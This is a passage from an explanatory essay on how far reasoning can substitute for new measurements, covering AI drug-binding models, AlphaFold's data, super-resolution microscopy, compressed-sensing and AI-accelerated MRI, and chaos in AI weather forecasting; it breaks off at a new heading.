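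*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a test in which Boltz-2 ranked a molecule that binds above one that doesn't about 75% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for older programs that fit molecules into protein pockets. But its predictions hardly changed when the testers altered the amino acids in the pocket, which suggests that it was interpolating between known examples instead of modelling the physics. Xi Chen also found a molecule whose measured binding strengths for two proteins had been swapped in a public database. Boltz-2 didn't reproduce the mistake, so it wasn't simply copying its training data.

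The clearest evidence that predictions are less accurate for proteins unlike those in the training data comes from *MIRAGE*. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) sorted 18,759 pairs of a protein and a small molecule, each with a measured binding strength, by how many structures from the protein's family a standard collection held by 2019. For Nesso-1, the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one) rose from about 0.1 in the least-studied families to about 0.5 in the best-studied.

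A much simpler program, which used basic features of the molecule and the protein, scored 0.41 on protein families it had never seen, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also tried guessing the average strength for each protein's family, ignoring the molecule. When the test families also appeared in the training data, this scored 0.56, almost as good as the elaborate models' 0.59. On a newly measured viral protein, ranking 643 molecules by weight alone gave a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.49 for Nesso-1 and 0.40 for Boltz-2.

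These results don't prove that the models memorise. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues admit that the less-studied families might simply be harder, and the viral protein is only one target. But other work also suggests memorisation. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a rival model, reports that both that model and Boltz-2 sometimes put a molecule into the pocket that was most common in the training data, even when the correct pocket was elsewhere. The models' confidence scores don't reliably warn of such errors. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) gives examples in which confidence stayed high while the share of correct predictions fell.

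Accurate predictions of proteins' shapes don't guarantee accurate predictions of binding strength. King, Cornwall and colleagues (2025), in *On fine-tuning Boltz-2 for protein-protein affinity prediction*, adapted Boltz-2 to predict how strongly two proteins bind, but it did worse than models that used only the proteins' sequences.

Related sequences can make up for some of the missing structures, because a protein that is new to the PDB can still have thousands of relatives in the sequence databases. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran Boltz-2 on 50 proteins from unfamiliar families, first with only each protein's own sequence and then with related sequences added. The share of molecules it placed correctly rose from 2% to 46%. For 50 proteins from familiar families, the share was 66% either way.

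### Collecting the missing data

Several groups have concluded that they need new measurements. Diamond Light Source, the British X-ray facility that leads a project called OpenBind, says a shortage of reliable binding data is the main reason AI has had little effect on drug discovery. OpenBind's first release contains X-ray images of 699 compounds on one viral protein and binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the Oxford Department of Statistics. The release is one of the largest public datasets for a single target, but it covers only one protein.

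Drug companies have many more structures but don't want to share them. Apheris' *Federated Learning* describes how the company trained OpenFold3, an open system similar to AlphaFold 3, on structures from AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda. Each firm trained the model inside its own systems and shared only the resulting changes to it. According to Apheris' *Federated Network*, the firms contributed more than 20,000 structures, which roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training. On 1,056 private structures kept out of training, the model beat the strongest public one by 10 percentage points on one measure of accuracy and 11 on another. It also beat every model trained on a single firm's data. These are Apheris' own figures. The test structures came from the same firms as the training structures, so the gain could be smaller on an entirely new kind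 of target.

Another approach is to make measurement cheaper. In a DNA-encoded library, chemists attach a different DNA tag to each compound and mix millions of them with a protein in one tube, much as the hospital tested mixtures of blood samples. They wash away whatever doesn't stick, then read the tags on the rest. *Hermes* (2026) trains a model to predict binding from the results of such screens, but doesn't claim to match the best existing models.

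Other developers add computed structures instead. In *SAIR*, Lemos, Beckwith and colleagues (2026) attached 5.2 million computed structures to existing measurements of drug activity. The activity figures were measured, but by the data processing inequality, the computed structures can't contain any information about the proteins beyond what went into the program that produced them. These structures may still help a model learn, as DeepMind's predicted structures helped AlphaFold 2.

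### What AlphaFold saved, and who had already paid

Researchers mostly no longer need to measure the structure of a protein that has many relatives and one stable shape. A computer can predict in minutes a structure that might have taken a laboratory years to measure. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database holds more than 260 million predictions. At $100,000 each, measuring all of these structures would have cost about $26 trillion, though nobody would have measured most of them and not every prediction is accurate.

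Other scientists had already paid for the data. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, writes that the achievement rested on decades of experimental work. Replacing the PDB alone would cost more than $20 billion today, and the sequences were an additional cost. Researchers mostly made these measurements for other reasons, such as understanding a particular enzyme. OpenFold's results suggest that DeepMind needed only part of them. A system trained on 10,000 structures, which would cost about $1 billion at the same average price, reached most of the accuracy. Better reasoning could therefore greatly reduce the cost of the data, but not eliminate it. A network with no structures to learn from would have to rely on correlated mutations or physics.

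A superintelligence might make much better use of the physics. The energies that determine how proteins bind and move follow from known laws, so in principle it could calculate them without a new experiment. Many of these questions require more data only because nobody can yet do the calculation accurately enough, and nobody knows how much the computation it requires could be reduced. But a protein's sequence does not contain some of the relevant facts, such as which other molecules are present in a particular cell and at what concentrations. Even a perfect prediction of binding would not establish whether a drug helps a patient.

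The predictions also make the remaining measurements easier. An X-ray pattern lacks part of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, and crystallographers often fill the gap with a guess based on a similar structure. Jumper and colleagues report that researchers were already using AlphaFold's predictions this way in 2021, and also using them to interpret maps from cryo-electron microscopes.

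## Microscopes and scanners that passed their stated limits

Biologists measure protein structures with X-rays and electrons partly because visible light is too coarse to show them, but light microscopes can watch living cells. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe calculated that a light microscope could not separate two objects closer together than about half the wavelength of the light. According to the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences' *About Stefan Hell's research*, scientists considered this limit insurmountable. Microscopists now regularly see details ten times finer.

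### Abbe's limit

Light spreads out when it passes through a lens, an effect called diffraction, so a glowing point appears in the image as a blurred spot. Abbe's formula is

smallest separation = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture).

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and a very good lens reaches about 1.4. With light of 500 nanometres (nm), the limit is 500 / (2 × 1.4), or about 180 nm. A gut bacterium is about 1,000 nm long, so it appears as a blob with little visible inside it.

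Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different spacings, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The microscope's lens passes wide stripes, dims narrower ones and loses those spaced more closely than Abbe's limit. Two specimens that differ only in stripes 100 nm apart therefore give the same image, and even a superintelligence could not tell them apart from that image alone.

In the late 1990s microscopists found a partial way round this by shining striped light on the specimen. If the specimen has stripes every 100 nm and the light has stripes every 200 nm, the two together produce a coarser pattern, as overlapping net curtains do. This pattern repeats every 200 nm, so the lens can pass it, and a computer can work out which fine stripes caused it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) explains that when the specimen's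 glow is proportional to the light that hits it, this method can at most double the resolution.

### Switching molecules on and off

Stefan Hell proposed a more powerful method in 1994, and his group demonstrated it in 2000. Biologists usually label the part of a cell they want to see with fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and emit redder light a few nanoseconds later. In Hell's method, stimulated emission depletion (STED), one laser excites the molecules in a spot about 180 nm wide. A second, redder laser shines in a ring around the same point. It makes excited molecules release their energy at once as light of the laser's own colour, which a filter blocks. Only the molecules near the dark centre of the ring still glow normally.

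The ring obeys Abbe's limit too, so its hole has no sharp edge. But the molecules go dark wherever the ring is bright enough, and turning up the laser moves that boundary inwards. The spot that still glows has a width of

wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture × √(1 + *I*/*I*s)),

where *I* is the ring's peak intensity and *I*s is the intensity at which it begins to switch off most of the molecules. If *I* is 99 times *I*s, the square root is 10 and the spot shrinks from 180 nm to 18 nm. The microscope moves both beams across the specimen and records the glow at each point. Nothing in the formula stops the width from shrinking towards zero, though very strong lasers damage living tissue.

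Another method locates molecules one at a time. Photons from a single molecule land on the detector at random points around its true position. If these points have a standard deviation of *s* and the detector records *N* photons, the variance of their average is *s*²/*N*, so the molecule's position is known to within about

*s* / √*N*.

If *s* is 100 nm, 100 photons locate the molecule to within 10 nm and 10,000 photons to within 1 nm.

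Averaging photon positions works only if the photons come from one molecule, because the average for two molecules lies somewhere between them. The molecules glowing at any one moment therefore have to be more than about 200 nm apart. But showing details of 20 nm requires a label at least every 10 nm, or about 10,000 per square micrometre.

Eric Betzig suggested in 1995 that microscopists could locate separate groups of molecules and combine the positions, but he had no good way to distinguish the groups. Two years later, W. E. Moerner's laboratory unexpectedly found that single molecules of a jellyfish protein blinked, went dark and could be revived with violet light. Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz's group then engineered a version that stays dark until violet light activates it. In 2006 Betzig and his colleagues used proteins of this kind in photoactivated localisation microscopy (PALM).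 A weak violet flash activates a few molecules at random, and another laser makes them glow until they burn out. A computer records the centre of each spot, and the cycle repeats. If four molecules per square micrometre glow in each cycle, locating 10,000 in that area takes 2,500 cycles. Xiaowei Zhuang's group published a similar method, STORM, the same year.

Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) points out that Abbe's limit still holds. Each spot in a PALM microscope is as blurred as it would have been in 1873. But the belief that light could never reveal finer detail also assumed that all the molecules in a spot glow together, and the new methods keep them from all glowing at once. Better analysis of old images could not have revealed the same detail, because in an ordinary fluorescence image from 1990, the light of thousands of molecules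 had already merged before the camera recorded it.

Reasoning led to the new measurements, and it could have done so sooner. Albert Einstein described stimulated emission in 1917 and physicists had lasers from 1960, so a better reasoner might have designed STED decades before Hell did. V. A. Okhonin patented the idea in the Soviet Union in 1986, though Hell did not know about it. It is less clear that reasoning alone could have produced PALM much earlier. Betzig had a plan by 1995 but needed a molecule he could switch on with light, which Moerner's group found by experiment.

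### Two stars closer than the limit

Astronomers cannot switch stars off, so they need another way to measure the distance between two stars whose images overlap. An ordinary camera records where each photon lands. Two equally bright stars a small distance *d* apart look like one slightly wider spot, because the variance of the photons' positions rises from *s*² for a single star to *s*² + *d*²/4. Halving the distance cuts this increase to a quarter, so for very close stars it is lost in the random scatter of the photons.

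Tsang, Nair and Lu (2015), in *Quantum Theory of Superresolution for Two Incoherent Optical Point Sources*, calculated how precisely any measurement allowed by quantum mechanics could determine *d*. They used Fisher information, which sets the smallest error that an unbiased estimate can have. The best possible measurement gets *N*/(4*s*²) from *N* photons, however close the stars are. The camera's information falls to zero as the stars get closer. When *d* is much smaller than *s*,

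camera's information / best possible information ≈ *d*² / (2*s*²).

If *d* is a tenth of *s*, the camera gets only 1/200 of the available information.

Tsang and colleagues also designed a detector that could, in theory, get all of it. It sorts photons by the shape of their light wave before counting them. A star exactly in line with the detector's centre produces a bell-shaped wave, and all its photons go into one channel. A star slightly to one side produces a wave that also contains a small component with two lobes, which sends a few photons into a second channel. The astronomer points the detector midway between the two stars, so both are slightly off-centre.

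If *d* is a tenth of *s*, about one photon in 1,600 enters the second channel. That is about 625 out of a million, and counting them gives *d* to within about 2%. The camera's error with the same million photons would be about 28%. A single star in the centre would send no photons into the second channel, so even a few photons there are informative.

The calculation assumes that the astronomer knows the midpoint, which an ordinary camera can find quite accurately. Sources of unequal brightness are harder, and *Quantum-limited superresolution of two arbitrary incoherent point sources* (2024) deals with a "resurgence" of the camera's problem in the more general case.

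The data processing inequality implies that no analysis of an old photograph can recover information about the two stars that the camera did not record. But Tsang and colleagues found the better measurement by calculation, using a method Carl Helstrom had developed by the 1970s. A superintelligence could have designed the detector without new observations of stars, then asked an astronomer to build it.

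### Scanning with fewer samples

Textbooks also gave a minimum number of measurements for an image. According to the sampling theorem, associated with Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, one can reconstruct a sound exactly from samples taken at twice its highest frequency. A compact disc holds 44,100 samples for each second of sound, enough for tones up to 22,050 hertz. By the same reasoning, an image needs about one measurement per pixel.

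This matters in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses magnetic fields and radio waves to image the inside of the body. The scanner measures the strengths of the striped patterns that make up the image, usually one line of measurements at a time. Each line adds to the time the patient must lie still.

The theorem assumes that the sound or image could be anything within its range of frequencies. Suppose instead that a row of 1,000 pixels is black except for one, whose position and brightness are unknown. The first measurement adds up the brightness of all the pixels and gives 7. The second multiplies each pixel's brightness by its position before adding, and gives 2,100. Since 2,100 / 7 = 300, the bright pixel is number 300, and its brightness is 7. Two measurements are therefore enough to recover the whole row, instead of 1,000.

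An image is sparse if only *k* of its *n* pixels are bright. Two such images can differ in at most 2*k* pixels, so 2*k* well-chosen exact measurements are enough in principle to tell any two sparse images apart. But finding the image by trying every arrangement of bright pixels would take far too long.

Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao proved in *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2006) that a much faster method usually works. Among all the images that fit the measurements, a computer chooses the one whose pixel values have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*, and the only measurement is *a* + 2*b* = 4. The method picks *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, whose sum is 2. Minimising the sum of the squares would give 0.8 and 1.6, so both pixels would be bright. One measurement cannot guarantee that the sparse answer is the true one, but with enough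 random measurements it almost always is.

If every measurement is a random mixture of all the pixels, the number needed is roughly

2*k* × ln(*n*/*k*).

For a million pixels, 10,000 of them bright, this comes to about 92,000 measurements. The sampling theorem would require a million, and 20,000 would be enough with unlimited computing. The gap between 20,000 and 92,000 resembles the one in the planted clique problem between the information limit and the limit of efficient methods. David Donoho developed similar results at the same time, and the approach became known as compressed sensing.

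Medical images contain large smooth areas, so a computer can describe them mainly by their edges. Candès, Romberg and Tao tested this idea on a simplified drawing of a head with 512 × 512 pixels. They kept 22 lines of 512 measurements each, about 4% of the total, and recovered the drawing exactly.

The scanner also has to skip the right lines. If it skips every second line, the image folds over on itself, producing a ghost that can look as sharp as the real anatomy. Skipping lines at random spreads the error out like noise, and a sparse image stands out against noise. This method cuts the time for a detailed brain scan from about nine minutes to about four at twofold acceleration and about two at fourfold.

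The sampling theorem is still true, since compressed sensing only replaces its assumption with a narrower one, which can also fail. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) explains that reconstruction methods balance the measured data against a prior, and that priors designed by hand can blur fine structures or weaken their signal. For example, the program may remove a faint texture inside an organ as if it were noise.

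### Neural networks as priors

Neural networks can learn a much more detailed prior from thousands of earlier scans. A network may learn, for example, what the folds of a brain usually look like and use this to clean up a quick, noisy scan.

The technique saves more time in some scans than in others. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, a scan of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, took 2 minutes 37 seconds instead of 3 minutes 51. Radiologists can also use the technique to get sharper pictures. *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* describes a knee protocol that halved pixel width from 0.4 to 0.2 mm and cut the total time slightly, from 10 minutes 14 seconds to 9 minutes 30. But smaller pixels don't prove that the scanner measured finer detail, because software can fill them in.

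*The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) reviews 93 studies of certified commercial tools, which typically make scans two to four times faster. In one study of 7,346 examinations in ordinary practice, the better of two tools cut scanning time by up to 53% and patients' time in the room by up to 41%. But only 27 of the 93 studies clearly tested whether radiologists could still find small abnormalities.

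Haller et al. describe several cases in which accelerated or sharpened scans may have been inaccurate. Two tiny suspected tumours in a patient's brain disappeared on an accelerated follow-up scan, then reappeared on the next standard one. In a study of 94 brain tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body, radiologists missed some of the smallest on accelerated scans. Haller et al. give the number missed as five but also report a sensitivity of 92%, which would mean seven or eight. An experimental image-sharpening program added a spot that looked like a lesion, enlarged one small fluid-filled space and removed another.

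In patients with multiple sclerosis, brain volume measured 0.9% lower on average with accelerated scans than with standard ones. Healthy people lose about 1% of their brain volume in a year, so a doctor comparing an old standard scan with a new accelerated one could mistake the difference between methods for a year of shrinkage.

Haller et al. judge that invented or missing lesions are probably rare at the usual two- to fourfold acceleration, though they say the problem is poorly investigated. One of them founded a medical AI company and another has a stake in one. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a less reassuring study, in which Hakim and colleagues compared one commercial tool with standard brain scans. Most accelerated images were of good or fair quality, but 84.8% of the sequences contained new artefacts (features that the scanning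 method creates and the body does not contain). This is compatible with Haller et al.'s judgement because an artefact need not look like a disease, but in two patients, bright spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for lesions.

Researchers also disagree about how easily noise can cause such errors. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that changes to the measurements too small to see can make a network invent structures, such as a groove on the surface of a brain, and concludes that ordinary noise could easily do the same. Haller et al., responding to earlier work of this kind, argue that someone has to design the harmful noise deliberately and that a real scanner is extremely unlikely to produce it. Real scans are better evidence on this question than designed noise, but few studies have looked for small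 errors in them.

Standard measures of image quality can miss false structures, because a false spot covers few pixels and barely changes the average error over the whole image. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) therefore compares images region by region. It also explains that false structures can arise when a program fills in parts of the object that contributed nothing to the measurements.

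### Why some invention is unavoidable

Iagaru and colleagues prove that better software cannot eliminate this kind of error. Several realistic images may produce the same measurements, allowing for noise. If the two most different ones differ by *D*, any image that a program returns must differ by at least *D*/2 from one of them, and either could be the truth. A program that returns realistic images, fits the data and always gives nearly the same answer will therefore invent or omit details of almost that size for some possible patient. Reducing *D* requires changing the measurement or ruling out more of the possible images.

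They tested this with a simulated scan eight times faster than normal. They took a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the middle of the brain, from one patient's scan. They removed the part of its pattern that the fast scan would have measured and pasted the rest into the scan of a patient without a cyst. The cyst still looked real, but the measurements were almost identical with and without it, and the network returned an image without a cyst in both cases.

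When they tried the same with an abnormal mass, the mass no longer looked like the original, because much of its pattern lay in the lines that the fast scan did measure. The fast scan therefore contained evidence about that mass, though hardly any about the cyst. The simulation used a single receiving coil, whereas hospital scanners combine several, each adding some information, so the exact results may not carry over to a hospital. But the proof applies to any scanner that leaves two realistic images indistinguishable.

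### A prior is not a measurement of this patient

Suppose that one patient in 100 has such a cyst and that the fast scan cannot reveal it. The likelihood ratio is one, so the probability of a cyst is still 1% after the scan. A program that always leaves the cyst out is right for 99% of patients and misses every cyst. If the program instead draws a cyst at random in 1% of images, it will draw 100 cysts in images of 10,000 patients, and only about one of those 100 patients will have a cyst. In both cases the images are realistic and the program's knowledge of anatomy is accurate, but the images give no information about whether a particular patient has a cyst.

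A superintelligence would have a better prior. It might know that cysts are more common at certain ages, and change the 1% to 2% for a particular patient. But somebody had to record that patient's age. Knowledge of other people can make each measurement of this patient more useful, but it can only supply the odds for a detail that no measurement bears on.

Iagaru and colleagues also trained networks to sharpen small, blurred images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. A network trained on images without noise made no visible errors on 100 test images, and could reconstruct even the digits missing from its training data. Another network, trained on noisy images, turned a 4 into a 9. The images determined the output when they were precise enough, but otherwise the network substituted a digit from its training data.

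Single-molecule microscopy also depends on a prior, the assumption that each spot of light comes from one molecule. Microscopists make this very probably true by activating only a few molecules at a time. A network that reconstructs a medical scan relies on the assumption that the patient resembles earlier patients. Nobody can ensure that, and doctors often order a scan because they suspect something unusual.

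Radiologists can still check a doubtful detail. Haller et al. suggest looking for it in neighbouring slices and in other types of image from the same examination. Hakim and colleagues did this with the spots in the temporal lobes, and the other images, including detailed three-dimensional ones, showed no lesions there. But hospitals usually run the accelerated scan in place of the standard one, so there is often no standard scan to compare it with. If the other images don't settle the question, the patient needs another scan.

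## Forecasting the weather

Forecasters measure the atmosphere throughout the day, but tomorrow's measurements come too late for today's forecast. They have to calculate the future from an imperfect estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, tiny errors in that estimate grow into large errors in the forecast.

### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger worked through a simple chaotic system for AI Impacts. Three disks with a radius of 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat board, 5 cm apart, and a pinball bounces between them without friction. Anyone who knew the ball's exact starting position and direction could work out its path with a ruler and compass.

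Now suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points that face in slightly different directions, so they bounce off at an angle to each other. If the disk's radius is *R* and the gap to the next disk is *L*, then by the time they reach that disk they are at least

*d* × 2*L*/*R* = *d* × (2 × 5)/2 = 5*d*

apart. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, grows to 10^(−10) × 5^12 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the middle of the next disk, the other may miss it altogether. One more bounce would make the error larger than the gap between the disks.

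More precise measurement helps surprisingly little. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows predictions for about three bounces. Making it a thousand times more accurate adds only about four, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and 5^4 is 625. In any system where errors double at a steady rate, a thousandfold improvement in accuracy extends predictions by about ten doubling times, because 2^10 is 1,024.

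Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing it with better than atomic precision. This overstates the quantum limit. For a ball weighing 80 grams, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of about 10^(−17) metres, ten million times finer than an atom. But that would add only ten bounces, and the jostling of the atoms in the ball and the disks would probably make the prediction fail much sooner. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict eight bounces better than people can, by designing better cameras or machining the parts more precisely. It would need to know the starting position to about 50 nanometres.

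### Why better observations might stop helping

In the pinball example, each improvement in precision lets us predict the same number of extra bounces. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this because air moves on many scales. A thunderstorm can develop in an hour, while a large winter storm takes days. An error in the position of a few small clouds therefore grows quickly, then spreads to the forecast of larger clouds and eventually of whole weather systems.

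A simplified version of the argument shows how this can produce a fixed limit. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from motions half the size of the largest weather patterns to the largest ones, and that each step further down takes 63% as long as the one above it. (In a standard theory of turbulence, eddies of half the size turn over in 2^(−2/3), or 63%, of the time.) The time for an infinitely small error to reach the top is then

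5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Observing motions a thousand times smaller than the largest ones would give forecasters about 13.4 of those days, and observing motions another thousand times smaller would add about three hours. The horizon stays finite however good the observations are. But if small motions developed no faster than large ones, every step would take five days, the sum would have no limit, and the atmosphere would behave like the pinball. Lorenz's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly small errors grow and how strongly they affect large weather patterns.

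The usual figure for the limit is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in 15 days, so a forecast is useless after about two weeks if its starting error is an eighth of the typical difference between two unrelated weather maps. This calculation alone sets no absolute limit, because a starting error a thousand times smaller would extend the useful forecast by about 50 days. Lorenz gave a reason to think the extra precision would not help. His simplified model also gave about two weeks, but it left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms, and he later accepted that criticism.

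More realistic simulations have changed the estimated limit on forecasting only a little. Researchers run a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how quickly the two runs diverge. The difference stops growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random errors, so the average still has a little skill for about 23 days.

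Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how these tiny errors spread. They grow fastest in thunderstorms and can scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air then carry them outwards, and after about two weeks they affect the largest weather patterns. Selz and Craig call this rapid spread from small scales to large ones the butterfly effect. This effect hardly matters to today's forecasts, because their starting errors are already large. By one estimate, it would become the main source of error only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Useful forecasts now reach nine or ten days, and another estimate is that the same reduction would extend them to about 15 days in the middle latitudes.

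### Where the past gains came from

Forecasts have improved by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast is now roughly as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. Selz and Craig credit both better models and better estimates of the starting conditions. Those estimates depend on the number of observations and on how well forecasters combine them with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, a step called data assimilation.

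Forecasting centres can partly separate the causes of better forecasts by running old observations through a modern system. The resulting forecasts are better than those made at the time, even though they use no additional measurements. In the northern hemisphere, which already had many weather balloons in 1980, better models and data assimilation seem to account for most of the improvement since then. Satellites made a larger difference in the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, but part of the gain there came from better use of the data. In the 1990s forecasters began to compare their models directly with the radiation that satellites measure, instead of with temperatures estimated from it.

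It is hard to say exactly how much each cause contributes, because a better model also extracts more information from each observation. If the short forecast is accurate, a measurement over France today also improves the estimate for Poland tomorrow, when the same air has moved there.

### AI models

AI weather models have continued this improvement without new instruments. Most learn from ERA5, a record of past global weather that the European forecasting centre made by running old observations through a physics-based model. A neural network learns to predict the weather 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. According to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, these models beat the best physics-based ones on the usual error scores for up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.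 These scores somewhat overstate their skill, because many AI models produce overly smooth forecasts, which reduces the average error but underestimates extreme wind and rain.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts had long doubted whether anyone could forecast the weather by learning from past data. One estimate was that it would take about 10^30 years of records, but about 40 years turned out to be enough. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another. The supposed shortage of data therefore came largely from the assumed method.

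Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started an AI weather model several times from almost identical conditions and found that the differences grew only slowly. In 2026 they tested six AI models, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather and DeepMind's GraphCast, with starting differences a thousand times smaller than the uncertainty in today's forecasts. They compared the results with a physics-based model detailed enough to simulate individual thunderstorms. None of the AI models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast error growth. In others, numerical noise in the computer made errors grow quickly, and for some models this depended on the type of processor.

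Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, on weaker evidence, about four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For weather features about 400 km across, three of the models began with as much variation between forecasts as the physics-based model did, which left little room for growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth as much and didn't catch up, but its grid is too coarse to represent features of that size well. Both teams also started their forecasts on the same date, 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America.

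Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a toy atmosphere, with 8 slow variables linked to 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different records of it. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but did not reproduce the fast growth of small errors. Networks trained on the full record reproduced the fast growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that a network trained on a coarse record learns the average effect of the fast motions without inheriting their rapidly growing errors.

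They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for only 2.0 days, although small errors grew more realistically in the one-hour network. This is weaker evidence than the toy atmosphere result, because a network that takes 24 times as many steps can add its own mistakes 24 times as often. The designers meant the short steps only to fill gaps between the long ones.

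These models can also produce realistic weather that has little to do with their starting data. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for up to two simulated years. Aurora, the most stable, produced plausible weather even when started from a picture of a cat. When given the weather of 1 January with the date set to 1 June, it switched to summer weather within days. As with the reconstructed brain scans, a realistic result can come almost entirely from the prior.

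### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test how long a forecast could stay accurate if it began from the best possible starting state. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 estimate for a given moment and compared its forecast with what happened. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, changed all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and ran the forecast again. They first tried to match the first two days, then gradually extended the period. The whole process took about four hours per forecast on a powerful chip.

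They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and matched the following 14 days. The squared error at day ten fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every forecast. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between its predicted departures from normal weather and the real ones is at least 0.6. These forecasts met that standard for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill until day 33.

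But Vonich and Hakim had chosen each starting state using the weather that the forecast was supposed to predict. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a proof that such starting states exist, not a way to find them in time for a real forecast. The adjusted state contains information from measurements taken over the following weeks. Similarly, someone who had filmed a pinball's first 20 bounces could search a simulation for a starting position that reproduced them, even if they could not have predicted the bounces.

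The forecasts that Vonich and Hakim fitted to 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary forecasts until about day 30, although the fit used no data from after day 14. This later skill is less impressive than it sounds, because the fit had kept the forecasts close to the real weather for two weeks. On day 15, a fitted forecast had about the same error as an ordinary one on day five. From then on, it should do about as well as an ordinary forecast started on day ten with fresh measurements.

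The adjustments may have corrected real errors in ERA5 or only compensated for faults in GraphCast. Some evidence favours real corrections. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks further from it, and weather balloon measurements also suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

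Vonich and Hakim (2026) strengthened this doubt in a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, which left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself for each of 36 dates in 2017. Changing the model with 90,112 adjustable numbers, equal to about 0.25% of its total, reduced the error at day ten by 86%, and using only 1,536 reduced it by 71%. A wrong starting state and a wrong model can therefore explain the same forecast errors about equally well, so GraphCast's fit to the weather isn't evidence for one over the other.

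They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this rule, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's average error over ten days by 31%, down from 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. The gains under this rule are probably closer to what a better starting state could achieve, though both models learned from ERA5 and may share its mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now write that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is more predictable than people thought.

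They had also suggested that AI models might lack the butterfly effect because small errors really have little influence on large weather patterns. The toy atmosphere is a good reason to doubt this, because its equations contain fast-growing errors that networks trained on a coarse record of it still missed. Networks trained on ERA5 could easily miss such errors too, so their behaviour is weak evidence of where the real limit lies.

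### Steering instead of predicting

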